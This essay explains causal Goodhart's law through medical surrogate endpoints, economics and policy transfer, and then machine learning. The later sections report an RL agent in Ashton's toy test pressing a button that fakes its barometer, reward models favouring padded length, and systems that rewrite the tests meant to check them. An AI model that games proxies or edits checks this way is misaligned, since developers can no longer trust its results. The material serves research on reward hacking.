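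Manheim's worry is also partly about people or AI systems that can act on a complicated system in many ways. He gives the example of killing birds because they eat crops, when the birds also eat insects that do more damage. A farmer who checked only whether birds eat grain would correctly find that they do, and still lose the harvest after killing them. The farmer could avoid this mistake by checking one effect, that of the number of birds on the whole harvest. But someone choosing among a thousand possible actions has a thousand such effects to check, and the birds may also affect other things people care about.

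## What can experiments show about a proxy?

A farmer who wants to know whether keeping birds away would protect the harvest can choose half the fields at random, hang nets over them and weigh the crop from every field. The nets are the lever A, the absence of birds is the proxy M and the harvest is the goal G. Because the farmer chose the fields at random, a difference in harvest that is too large to be luck must be an effect of the nets. But a bigger harvest under the nets would not show that the missing birds were the reason, because the nets might also have kept off hail.

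### What a trial of the lever leaves open

Randomizing a lever A measures its effects on the proxy M and the goal G. If both go up, A may have raised G by raising M (A → M → G), or it may have raised each of them separately (M ← A → G).

Comparing people who have the same value of M, some with the lever and some without, may not show whether the lever works only through M. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that M and G can share causes even in a randomized trial, because M takes its value after the lever has acted. The two groups can then differ in G even if the lever works only through M.

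The office where late hours add nothing to output shows how far wrong this check can go. Hours there are motivation plus noise of the same variance, and output is twice motivation plus separate noise. The manager tosses a coin for each employee. Those who get heads stay 2 units longer than they otherwise would, and nothing else about them changes, so average output is the same for heads and tails. Now compare two people who both stay 2 units longer than the old average. The one who got tails chose those hours, and people who do so have an average motivation of 1. The one who got heads would otherwise have stayed for the average time, and such people have an average motivation of 0. Their expected outputs are 2 and 0. Writing a = 1 for heads and a = 0 for tails,

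E(G | M = m, A = a) = m − 2a

An analyst who fitted this equation would conclude that each unit of hours adds 1 to output, and that the coin toss lowers output by 2 through some other route. These two errors cancel, so the analyst would correctly estimate the coin toss's total effect as zero but misunderstand why it is zero.

The coin toss is a clean lever, so the manager can divide the change in output by the change in hours to get the true effect of an hour, which is 0. Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, warns that even an experiment that randomizes M does not measure how much of the effect of another lever, A, passes through M, because randomizing M stops A from affecting it. If everyone responds alike, we can calculate this amount by multiplying the effect of A on M by the effect of M on G, but if people respond differently, the product can have the wrong sign.

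### Prentice's criteria

Medical researchers have a practical reason to care about this. A trial that counts deaths may take ten years, while one that uses a blood test or a scan as a surrogate endpoint may take one. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate: a test of whether the treatment affects M must also be a valid test of whether it affects G. Statisticians usually give his criteria for checking this as four:

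- The treatment affects M.
- The treatment affects G.
- M and G are associated.
- Among patients with the same M, the treatment makes no further difference to G, or P(G | M, A) = P(G | M).

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) reviews the objections to Prentice's criteria. The last criterion requires the surrogate M to account for the whole effect of the treatment, which few surrogates could do. A statistical test can reject that claim but can't prove it, so a poor surrogate is more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one. The criteria also match Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are binary.

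MacCormick and colleagues add that the criteria do not account for common causes of M and G, which is the most serious objection for causal Goodhart. The last criterion relies on the same comparison that misled the analyst in the coin-toss example. Suppose again that a lever adds 2 units to hours, and that two offices have the same motivation as before.

| Effect of one unit of hours | What else the lever does | Total effect on output | Difference in output at equal hours | Last criterion |
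|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | Nothing | +0.5 | −2 | Fails |
| 0 | A free meal adds 2 to output | +2 | 0 | Passes |

In the upper row, the whole effect runs through hours, yet hours fail the test. In the lower row, hours pass even though none of the effect runs through them, because the benefit of the meal exactly offsets the lower motivation of the people the lever kept late. An exact match would be a coincidence, but a trial of ordinary size could not distinguish it from a near match.

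In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail result with a percentage, the "proportion explained", which is 1 − (the difference at equal M ÷ the total effect). This is 100% for the lower row and 1 − (−2 ÷ 0.5), or 500%, for the upper row. MacCormick and colleagues note that the measure can exceed 100%, and that its confidence interval is wide unless the treatment's effect on G is more than four times that effect's standard error.

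Later definitions used causal terms. In 2004, Steffen Lauritzen proposed the "strong surrogate", through which the treatment has its entire effect on the goal. But in 2007, Hua Chen and colleagues showed that a treatment can lower the goal even when it raises a strong surrogate and the surrogate raises the goal.

### The surrogate paradox without side effects

The drugs in the arrhythmia trial produced a surrogate paradox by harming patients through another route. Chen's version needs no other route, only people who respond differently. Suppose that a population consists of two equal halves:

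| | Effect of the lever on M | Effect of one unit of M on G | Effect of the lever on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second half | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |

A perfect experiment on the lever would find that it raises M by 1.5 on average. A perfect experiment on M would find that each unit raises G by 1 on average. Multiplying the two predicts a gain of 1.5, but the lever lowers G by 1.5, because it raises M only in the people whom M harms. In general, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

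−1.5 = (1.5 × 1) + (−3)

The covariance, which neither experiment measures, is −3 because the people whose M responds most to the lever are those whose G responds worst to M.

The paradox can occur even when M harms no one. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example from Chen's paper, in which M is a regular heartbeat and G is survival. For 30% of patients, a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival from 0 to 98%, but the drug lowers their chance of having one from 98% to 79%. For the other 70%, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but a regular heartbeat raises their chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. On average, the drug makes a regular heartbeat 62 percentage points more likely and a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30 points, yet the drug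 lowers the chance of survival by about 5 points.

Yin and colleagues show that, for a strong surrogate where M and G are each either good or bad, the paradox is impossible if the average effect of M on G exceeds a threshold. One form of the threshold is the share of treated people whose M is bad plus the share of untreated people whose M and G are both good. In Chen's example these shares are 7% and 30%, so the threshold is 37 percentage points. The effect is only 30 points, so the criterion correctly does not rule out the paradox. To use the criterion, a researcher must already know the average effect of M on G and that the treatment affects G only through M.

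An average improvement can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the treatment never lowers anyone's M and a higher M never harms anyone. The case meets Prentice's last criterion, and the treatment improves G by 3 percentage points on average, yet it makes G worse for 23.5% of people. Warfarin is a real drug with this kind of risk, since it prevents strokes in many patients but causes fatal bleeding in a few.

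### Three conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) restates three conditions from a 2024 paper by Layla Parast and colleagues. If all three hold, a treatment that improves M cannot make G worse on average.

1. With or without the treatment, people with a higher M are more likely to exceed any given level of G.
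2. The treatment makes people more likely to exceed any given level of M.
3. At every value of M, treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to exceed any given level of G.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can change the untreated group to match the treated group in two steps. First, we give it the treated group's values of M but keep its own relationship between M and G. Average G cannot fall, because M has moved up and a higher M goes with a higher G. Then we switch to the treated group's relationship, and average G still cannot fall because of the third condition.

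The first condition rules out a proxy that looks good on average but is a bad sign for some levels of the goal. The second rules out a treatment that increases average M by raising it a lot for some people while lowering it for many others. If M and G have no common cause, the third rules out harm by routes other than M, as when a drug makes a patient's heartbeat regular but kills the patient.

The paradox with two halves does not meet the first condition. Suppose that in each half M starts at 1 or 4 equally often, and G equals −M in the first half and 3M in the second.

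| Value of M | Untreated: share of people | Untreated: average G | Treated: share of people | Treated: average G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | – | 25% | −7 |
| All | 100% | 2.5 | 100% | 1 |

In records of untreated people, average G rises by exactly one unit for each unit of M. Among treated people, those with the highest M have by far the lowest G. A researcher couldn't have predicted this from the averages in the records, which contain nobody with an M of 7. But the condition requires more than a rising average, and a careful researcher would have seen a warning in the records. Every untreated person with an M of 1 has a G above −2, but only half of those with an M of 4 do.

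Researchers can check the second condition in a trial that measures only M. The other two involve G, so checking them requires a study that measures G. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that when all the conditions can be checked, the effect on G is already known, so the conditions aren't needed. To rely on them in a new trial, researchers have to assume that M and G are related in the same way as before. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) makes such assumptions and describes them as strong and untestable.

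The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. In the office where each unit of hours adds 0.25 to output, a lever that adds 2 units of hours and does nothing else raises output by 0.5. It still fails the third condition, because the people it kept late produce 2 units less than others who work the same hours. A failed condition is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the proxy will mislead.

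Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the relationship in the new trial would have to be for the treatment to do harm. If only an extreme difference would do it, the surrogate is fairly safe. The E-value applies similar reasoning to hidden common causes. With one earlier study, the researcher has to guess how much the relationship might vary. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate the variation from several earlier trials:

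1. For treated and untreated people separately, fit an average curve of G against M, and estimate how far the curves of single trials stray from it.
2. Draw a random curve of that kind for each group and apply it to the values of M in the new trial. This gives one possible effect on G.
3. Repeat this, for example 500 times, and count how often the effect is negative.

The resulting share estimates the probability that the treatment does harm. This estimate is reliable only if the new trial's curves belong to the same family as the old ones, and a drug that works in a new way might not meet that condition. The mathematical guarantees also apply as the number of earlier trials grows without limit, but researchers may have only a handful.

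### Comparing effects across trials

If many past trials measured both M and G, researchers can check whether the treatments that raised M most also raised G most, without knowing the mechanism. They plot each trial's effect on G against its effect on M. The trial-level R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in effects on G that the effects on M account for.

A proxy can correlate with the goal across patients even when treatments that raise the proxy do not reliably improve the goal. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares surrogates for cancer treatments. One is pathological complete response, meaning that a pathologist finds no invasive tumour in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Breast cancer patients who had a complete response were much less likely to relapse or die, with a hazard ratio of 0.44. But drugs that produced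 more complete responses did not reliably delay relapse or death.

| Proxy | Goal | Trials | Patients | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, breast cancer | Survival without relapse or other events | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Overall survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
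| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

Common causes explain how a proxy can predict the goal well across patients but poorly across trials. A patient with a less aggressive tumour is more likely to have a complete response and more likely to survive, whatever drug she takes. The two outcomes therefore correlate within every trial, even if the drugs' effects on them are unrelated.

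Because disease-free survival succeeded as a proxy, researchers could use it to finish trials in about half the time. In these trials, about six years passed before 20% of patients had relapsed or died, and about thirteen before 20% had died. However, disease-free survival agrees with overall survival partly because a death counts as an event under both measures. Buyse and colleagues' analysis also left out one trial whose result did not fit.

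A low R² does not prove that the proxy has no effect on the goal. Doctors see the proxy, and may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumour has not disappeared. If that saves them, the drug with fewer complete responses ends up with the same survival as the other drug. Better treatments after a relapse may similarly have weakened the link in colorectal cancer. The older R² was correct for its time, but someone who relied on it ten years later would have expected too much from an improvement in the proxy.

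A high R² does not prove that the proxy causes the goal. Suppose that ten offices each raised motivation by a different amount, through changes such as better pay or a kinder manager. If each unit of motivation adds 1 to hours and 2 to output, and hours themselves don't affect output, then the effects on hours would predict the effects on output perfectly. But an eleventh office that ordered everyone to stay late would raise hours without raising output. A high R² is evidence about interventions similar to those already tried.

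Even when the trial-level relationship is good, a single treatment may raise M and lower G. Suppose that the effect on G is on average half the effect on M, and that individual trials vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new drug that raises M by 0.4 should raise G by 0.2, but it has a 25% chance of lowering G. To reduce that chance to 5%, the drug would have to raise M by about 1. Statisticians call this minimum effect on M the surrogate threshold effect.

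Hughes and colleagues recently extended trial-level evaluation to thousands of candidate proxies at once. They looked for gene activity one day after a flu vaccination that would predict the antibody response four weeks later, which is itself a proxy for not catching flu. Effects on a combination of seven groups of genes agreed closely with effects on antibodies, with a concordance of 0.94 (1 is perfect). They tested the combination on people they had set aside from the same four studies, but have not yet tested it in a new study.

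### The surrogate index

Economists have the same trouble with job training, whose effect on lifetime earnings takes decades to appear. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early outcomes into a "surrogate index". An analyst uses older records of both the early outcomes and the long-term goal to fit an equation that predicts the goal from the early outcomes. The analyst then applies this equation to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction for people with and without the programme.

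Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomized job-training programme in California. They used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The estimate was accurate, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

The estimate is correct if the programme affects the goal only in ways that the early outcomes capture, and if the early outcomes predict the goal equally well in the old records and the new experiment. The first condition is Prentice's last criterion applied to a set of proxies. Several proxies together can meet it when one alone can't. In the office where late hours add nothing, an index based on hours alone would predict that a rule adding 2 units of hours raises output by 2 units. If the records also contained motivation, the fitted equation would give hours a weight of 0 and motivation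 a weight of 2. The rule doesn't change motivation, so the index would correctly predict no gain. Adding a hundred other proxies that only reflect motivation would not correct the index as completely as adding motivation itself.

Internet companies can test such methods on a large scale because they run thousands of A/B tests, experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. In 2023 Vickie Zhang and colleagues used 200 tests at Netflix to compare an index based on the first 14 days with the actual effect at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but many product changes make no detectable difference, and the two measures can agree because neither shows an effect. The index would have picked out only about two-thirds to four-fifths of the changes that were clear improvements at 63 days. The task was also easier than predicting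 the long-term outcome from something else, because the proxies were early measurements of that outcome.

An experiment can make a worse product look better if it uses the wrong metric. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi's team recommended instead counting how often people came back to the search engine.

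Past experiments can help a company find better metrics, but small effects cause a statistical trap. The same users supply the estimates for M and G, so luck moves both together. Suppose that a company runs many tests with 2,000 users in each group, and that M and G are related between users as in the office model with no effect of hours. Sampling error then has a variance of 0.002 in the estimated effect on M, and the errors in the two effects have a covariance of 0.002. If the true effects on M also have a variance of 0.002 between tests, a line through the estimates has a slope of

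0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.002) = 0.5

although raising M does nothing for G. With 200,000 users in each group the slope would be about 0.01. Running more tests of the same small size would not help. Researchers at Google and Netflix have published methods that subtract this shared error before choosing a metric. Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that the best proxy also depends on the size of the next experiment, since a small one gains more from a steady metric than from one that tracks the goal closely but is very noisy.

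### Will it work here?

All these methods use results from one place or time to predict results in another. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes the claim that a policy works somewhere, which a randomized trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us. Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited the programme and others like it with at least half of the improvement. Bangladesh copied the programme, but after six years, according to Save the Children, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the programme as in those without it.

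The proxy had improved in Bangladesh, where carers in the programme areas knew more about nutrition than carers elsewhere. But their knowledge could improve a child's diet only if they controlled the food, and men did the shopping, while in many households the mother-in-law decided who ate what. Families also gave the child the extra food but passed the child's usual share to somebody else.

Cartwright writes the effect of a policy as an equation. In the letters used here,

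G = a + bA + W

where W stands for other causes. A trial measures the average of b, but b depends on what she calls support factors, such as who controls the food. Two places will have the same average only if they have the same mix of these factors, or by luck. She adds that the policy also needs the same causal law in both places, an unbroken chain of steps from policy to goal, and a correct account of what the policy amounts to locally. Teaching mothers meant "teaching the person who controls the food" in Tamil Nadu, and something else in Bangladesh.

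Weinberger thinks this last requirement is important but hard to use in advance. Mothers in Tamil Nadu may also have supervised the children. Someone who knew only the Indian results could not tell whether to teach whoever controls the food or whoever looks after the child, and in Bangladesh these might be different people. He suggests studying the steps between policy and goal in the original trial. Local knowledge can also help. An evaluator learned about the mothers-in-law from anthropologists' writing.

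When researchers know which support factor matters and have measured it, they can recalculate the average effect for a different district. Suppose that early algebra raises the scores of well-prepared pupils by 4 points and lowers those of other pupils by 6. In a district where 80% are well prepared, a trial would find an average gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points. In a district where 40% are well prepared, the same policy would cause an average loss of 2 points. This calculation requires the effect within each group to be the same in both districts. Cartwright points out that a district would do better to offer the course only to the pupils it helps than to copy the trial's mix of pupils.

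A change of scale can alter a policy's effect within every group. Smaller classes raised reading scores in a Tennessee experiment, but the effect changed when California cut class sizes and ran short of teachers and classrooms. Weinberger notes that checking for missing support factors, such as teachers and classrooms, is a good way to rule a policy out. It helps less when the factors are present in a different amount, for example if California had found enough teachers but they were less experienced.

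Researchers can study how a programme's effects depend on its scale by randomizing whole areas. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in 2013 with a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to have the programme cover none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers. People in the programme were more likely to find steady jobs than people in the same area who were not in it. But some of this gain came at the expense of those outside the programme, who did worse than similar people in areas without it. In a trial within a single town, jobs that passed from one applicant to another would have looked like jobs gained.

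## Do machine learning systems make this mistake?

Garrabrant had no good AI example of causal Goodhart in 2017, because he thought few AI systems acted in settings where the problem could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. Manheim was less confident. In 2018 he predicted that causal mistakes would appear once people put AI systems to full use, rather than in earlier tests, because test designers usually understand what each available action will do.

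Either a system or its developers can make this mistake. A system rewarded for achieving the goal G may wrongly treat raising the proxy M as a way to achieve it. Developers may also train a system to raise M because they wrongly expect this to raise G, in which case the system does what its training rewards and the mistake is the developers'.

### A dog with a barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test of the first kind. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards which ones to repeat. Here the program plays a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. In each period the air pressure X is high or low with equal probability. The barometer M shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time, and the weather in the next period matches the pressure 90% of the time (sun for high, rain for low).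 The goal G is the reward from the walk:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With a coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without a coat | −8 | 8 |

The dog can go out with a coat, go out without one, wait for the next period, or press a button that makes the barometer read high in the next period. Waiting and pressing each carry a penalty of 1. The button does not affect the pressure.

After a high reading that nobody has tampered with, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Going out without a coat is then worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After pressing the button, the chance of sun is only 50%, and the same walk is worth 0. If the dog always goes out without a coat on a high reading, its average reward depends on what it does when the reading is low (ignoring any discount for later rewards):

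| What the dog does at a low reading | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Waits for a high reading | 4.12 |
| Puts on its coat and goes out | 3.48 |
| Presses the button, then goes out without a coat | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each with their default settings. DQN stores its experiences and learns from batches of them, while A2C learns only from experiences produced by its current strategy. When the inputs included the pressure, neither algorithm learned to press the button. When the inputs were only the barometer reading and the current weather, DQN learned to press it in all ten runs, with a mean reward of 2.05, while A2C learned to wait in all ten, with a mean reward of 4.15.

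A2C waited for a high proxy value before acting, while DQN tried to raise the proxy itself, which did not advance the goal. DQN would have done better to adapt to the conditions that the proxy indicated.

In a second experiment the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, so the current weather also gave some information. DQN again pressed the button in all ten runs, though in two of them it also responded somewhat to the weather. Its mean reward was 0.87, compared with 3.58 for A2C, which never pressed.

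### Why did only one algorithm press the button?

Ashton suggests that DQN's memory holds walks that followed natural high readings and walks that followed a press, with nothing to tell them apart, so the good walks raise the value of every high reading. DQN also learns from experiences it gathered under other strategies, so it could credit pressing for walks that involved no press. Ashton did not test this hypothesis.

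A rival explanation is that the program's inputs did not include whether it had just pressed the button. With that information, it could have learned when to ignore the barometer, and Ashton accepts that adding past actions to the inputs might solve the problem. But A2C had the same limited inputs and never pressed the button, so the missing information cannot by itself explain why the two algorithms behaved differently.

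The arithmetic suggests how the missing information could have misled DQN. In its standard form, DQN values an action by adding the immediate reward to its estimate of what the next state is worth. Let H be the estimated value of a high reading and L that of a low one. With Ashton's discount of 0.95 per period, the two actions are worth

pressing: −1 + 0.95H

waiting: −1 + 0.95(0.5H + 0.5L)

Pressing looks better than waiting whenever H is greater than L, because pressing always brings a high reading and waiting brings one only half the time. A program that cannot tell a pressed reading from a natural one has to give both the same value, H, so more experience would not teach it to wait. The mixture in memory does affect the choice between pressing and going out in a coat at a low reading. Going out in a coat is worth 1.84, so pressing looks better only if more than about 58% of the high readings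 in memory are natural.

A2C, in the software library that Ashton used, adds up the rewards from several actual steps before relying on an estimate. Most of the dog's decisions end within a few steps, so a wet walk after a press counts directly against pressing. If this is right, the difference comes more from how the algorithms pass rewards back to earlier actions than from what they keep in memory. Running DQN with longer sequences of actual rewards would test this explanation.

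Ashton designed this toy problem as a trap, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur elsewhere. But it is evidence against the idea that learning by trial and error is enough to prevent them. DQN repeatedly pressed the button and took the walk during 100,000 training episodes, but didn't learn that pressing was useless.

### Reward models and long answers

Developers want a language model to give good answers, but people cannot judge every answer it writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human comparisons between answers, and use its score (M) in place of answer quality (G).

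Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, described how causal Goodhart could arise here. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better:

length ← informativeness → quality

If human raters often prefer longer answers, a reward model that rewards length will predict many of their comparisons correctly. A language model trained on its score can write longer answers that contain no more information.

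The reward model may do this even if it can also detect informativeness, but only imperfectly. In the office where late hours had no effect, an analyst who measured motivation with one questionnaire still credited each late hour with 0.67 units of output. A reward model that measured informativeness as badly would credit length in the same way.

People may also simply prefer long answers. In that case padding does raise their ratings, but the ratings are a poor measure of quality. Finding out what causes high ratings would not remove length from the reward model, because length would be one of the causes.

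Gao and colleagues did not isolate causal Goodhart in their experiments. To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a large "gold" reward model as the standard of quality and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller ones, either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-n", which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

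gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), but the smaller model's score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues thought that extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall. They expected causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but doesn't reverse it. They used answer length as an example of both the extremal and the causal kind, so a finding that answers have become too long would not show which was responsible.

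Their expectation about causal Goodhart holds only if useless length is harmless. If padding makes an answer harder to read, rewarding it can lower quality from the start, as late hours did in the office example when they tired people. However, best-of-n only selects among answers the model has already written, so by Garrabrant's test the fall in gold score under that method was not causal Goodhart. The gold scores from reinforcement learning looked similar when plotted against the proxy score, which suggests that other mechanisms were important there too.

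*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys real cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It describes the most common form as amplifying superficial traits, such as length or a deferential tone, that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

Their survey also covers systems that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, which is a clearer case of causal Goodhart than long answers. Working code makes the tests pass (M ← G), so editing the tests doesn't make the code work, just as pushing the needle of a fuel gauge doesn't add fuel.

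### Training on rewritten answers

One response is to train the reward model on examples that separate quality from the features that accompany it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair counts as the winner.
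3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so a reward model that still prefers the longer one is responding to something irrelevant.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original human comparisons.

The third step is necessary because rewriting an answer to change one property can also change others. A clearer version may be longer, for example, and the reward model could learn to give higher scores for length.

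The method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models choose the better of two answers, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better than the alternatives at picking the best of many answers.

The rewrites are interventions on the text, which an analyst who has only records cannot make. But Srivastava and colleagues assume that only the listed attributes determine quality, and the labels on the new pairs follow from that assumption. If the list left out brevity, for example, the rewritten pairs would not reveal that readers care about it. To test length directly, researchers could pad randomly chosen answers and ask people to judge the results. Srivastava and colleagues avoid changing such features directly because developers may not know which ones the reward model has picked up. Their method can therefore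 reduce reliance on unidentified features, but it does not test the assumption about what determines quality.

### Adjusting the score

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. The reward model scores each step of a solution to a maths problem, and a search program keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. In one example, the reward model gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Song and colleagues attribute such errors to patterns such as step length or stock phrases, which the people or programs that labelled the training data may have favoured.

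To find these patterns, Song and colleagues train sparse autoencoders, networks that break down the reward model's internal activity into separate features, few of them active at once. They look for features whose activity differs between normal steps and steps that received undeserved high scores. They then estimate each step's score with and without the pattern, and average the two using the back-door formula. Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the pattern and 0.3 without it. If both cases get equal weight, as they propose, the adjusted score is 0.6 whether or not the step contains the pattern.

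The adjustment improved accuracy on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, whereas changing randomly chosen features had little effect. Song and colleagues published the method in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

The causal graph behind it is doubtful. The back-door formula needs a common cause of the solution and its score, but the length of a step is part of the step. Fixing the text also fixes its length, so there is nothing left to average over. In practice the formula keeps the pattern from affecting the score, which may be useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of the solution on anything.

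The method also chooses features by correlation, picking those that occur with undeserved scores. Comparing them with random features does involve an intervention inside the reward model, and it supports the claim that the chosen features influence the score. The comparison doesn't show whether those features are related to correct reasoning, and the improved accuracy is only indirect evidence that they are not. The original failure is also not causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because the search program selects among steps that a language model has already written.

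### Correcting one bias and getting another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) investigated what can happen after a developer removes one unwanted feature from the reward. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against an existing reward model and subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They ran the training four times at each penalty level.

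| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes.

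Removing the reward for one feature can shift optimisation onto a correlated one, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and a developer then sets the weight on length to 0. Suppose also that both features follow bell curves with a variance of 1 in the language model's original answers. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from those answers. With a penalty of strength 1, training changes each feature's average by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

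| Correlation of length and confidence in the original answers | Change in confidence with length rewarded | Change in confidence after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

In the first row, longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more hedging. The reward for length lowers confidence by 0.5, which cancels the increase from the direct reward for confidence. Once the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises. In the last row, the same correction halves the rise in confidence.

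All three rows use the same reward model and the same correction. Only the language model differs, so a developer who tested the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would get the same results each time. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. RewardBench's accuracy scores are computed this way. The paper cites a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model.

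They also retested published corrections by using the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. When a set of questions was pooled, one correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Pooling hid the fact that, among answers to the same question, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. On a set of mathematical problems, one of the corrected reward models picked answers that were 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

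Of 30 published works on such corrections, five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve others reported better quality in the optimised answers but did not track other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the optimised answers.

The training experiment does test causation, because the researchers changed only the penalty, but it doesn't establish why accuracy fell. Greater confidence might have made the answers worse. Alternatively, the penalty might have affected confidence and accuracy separately, because shorter answers gave the model less space to reason. Training the model to write shorter answers while holding its confidence steady would help distinguish these explanations.

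The corrections do not test causation. In the standard form that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, the developer fits a linear model that predicts the score from several features, then subtracts the part predicted from length. They describe this as removing an association, and argue that identifying length's causal contribution would require assumptions that human comparisons cannot support.

They recommend that developers optimise two or more different language models with the corrected reward model, then measure the quality of the answers and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy, meaning the tendency to agree with the user. They include sycophancy because a length penalty might encourage it. Among 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others.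 In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly. Even a correction that passes all these checks could have shifted the bias to a feature that nobody measured.

### Correlation and matching

A causal account of these failures also has to include what the model can observe, because the same causal graph can mislead one learner but not another. For example, DQN pressed the barometer's button only when it couldn't see the pressure. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns without taking account of the causal structure can end up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. Their graphs contain the goal, the proxy, the variables the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, a new one that they call "mirror confounding", and a "cascading"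 structure adapted from earlier work. A reward model that gives credit for length fits the first, with informativeness as the confounder.

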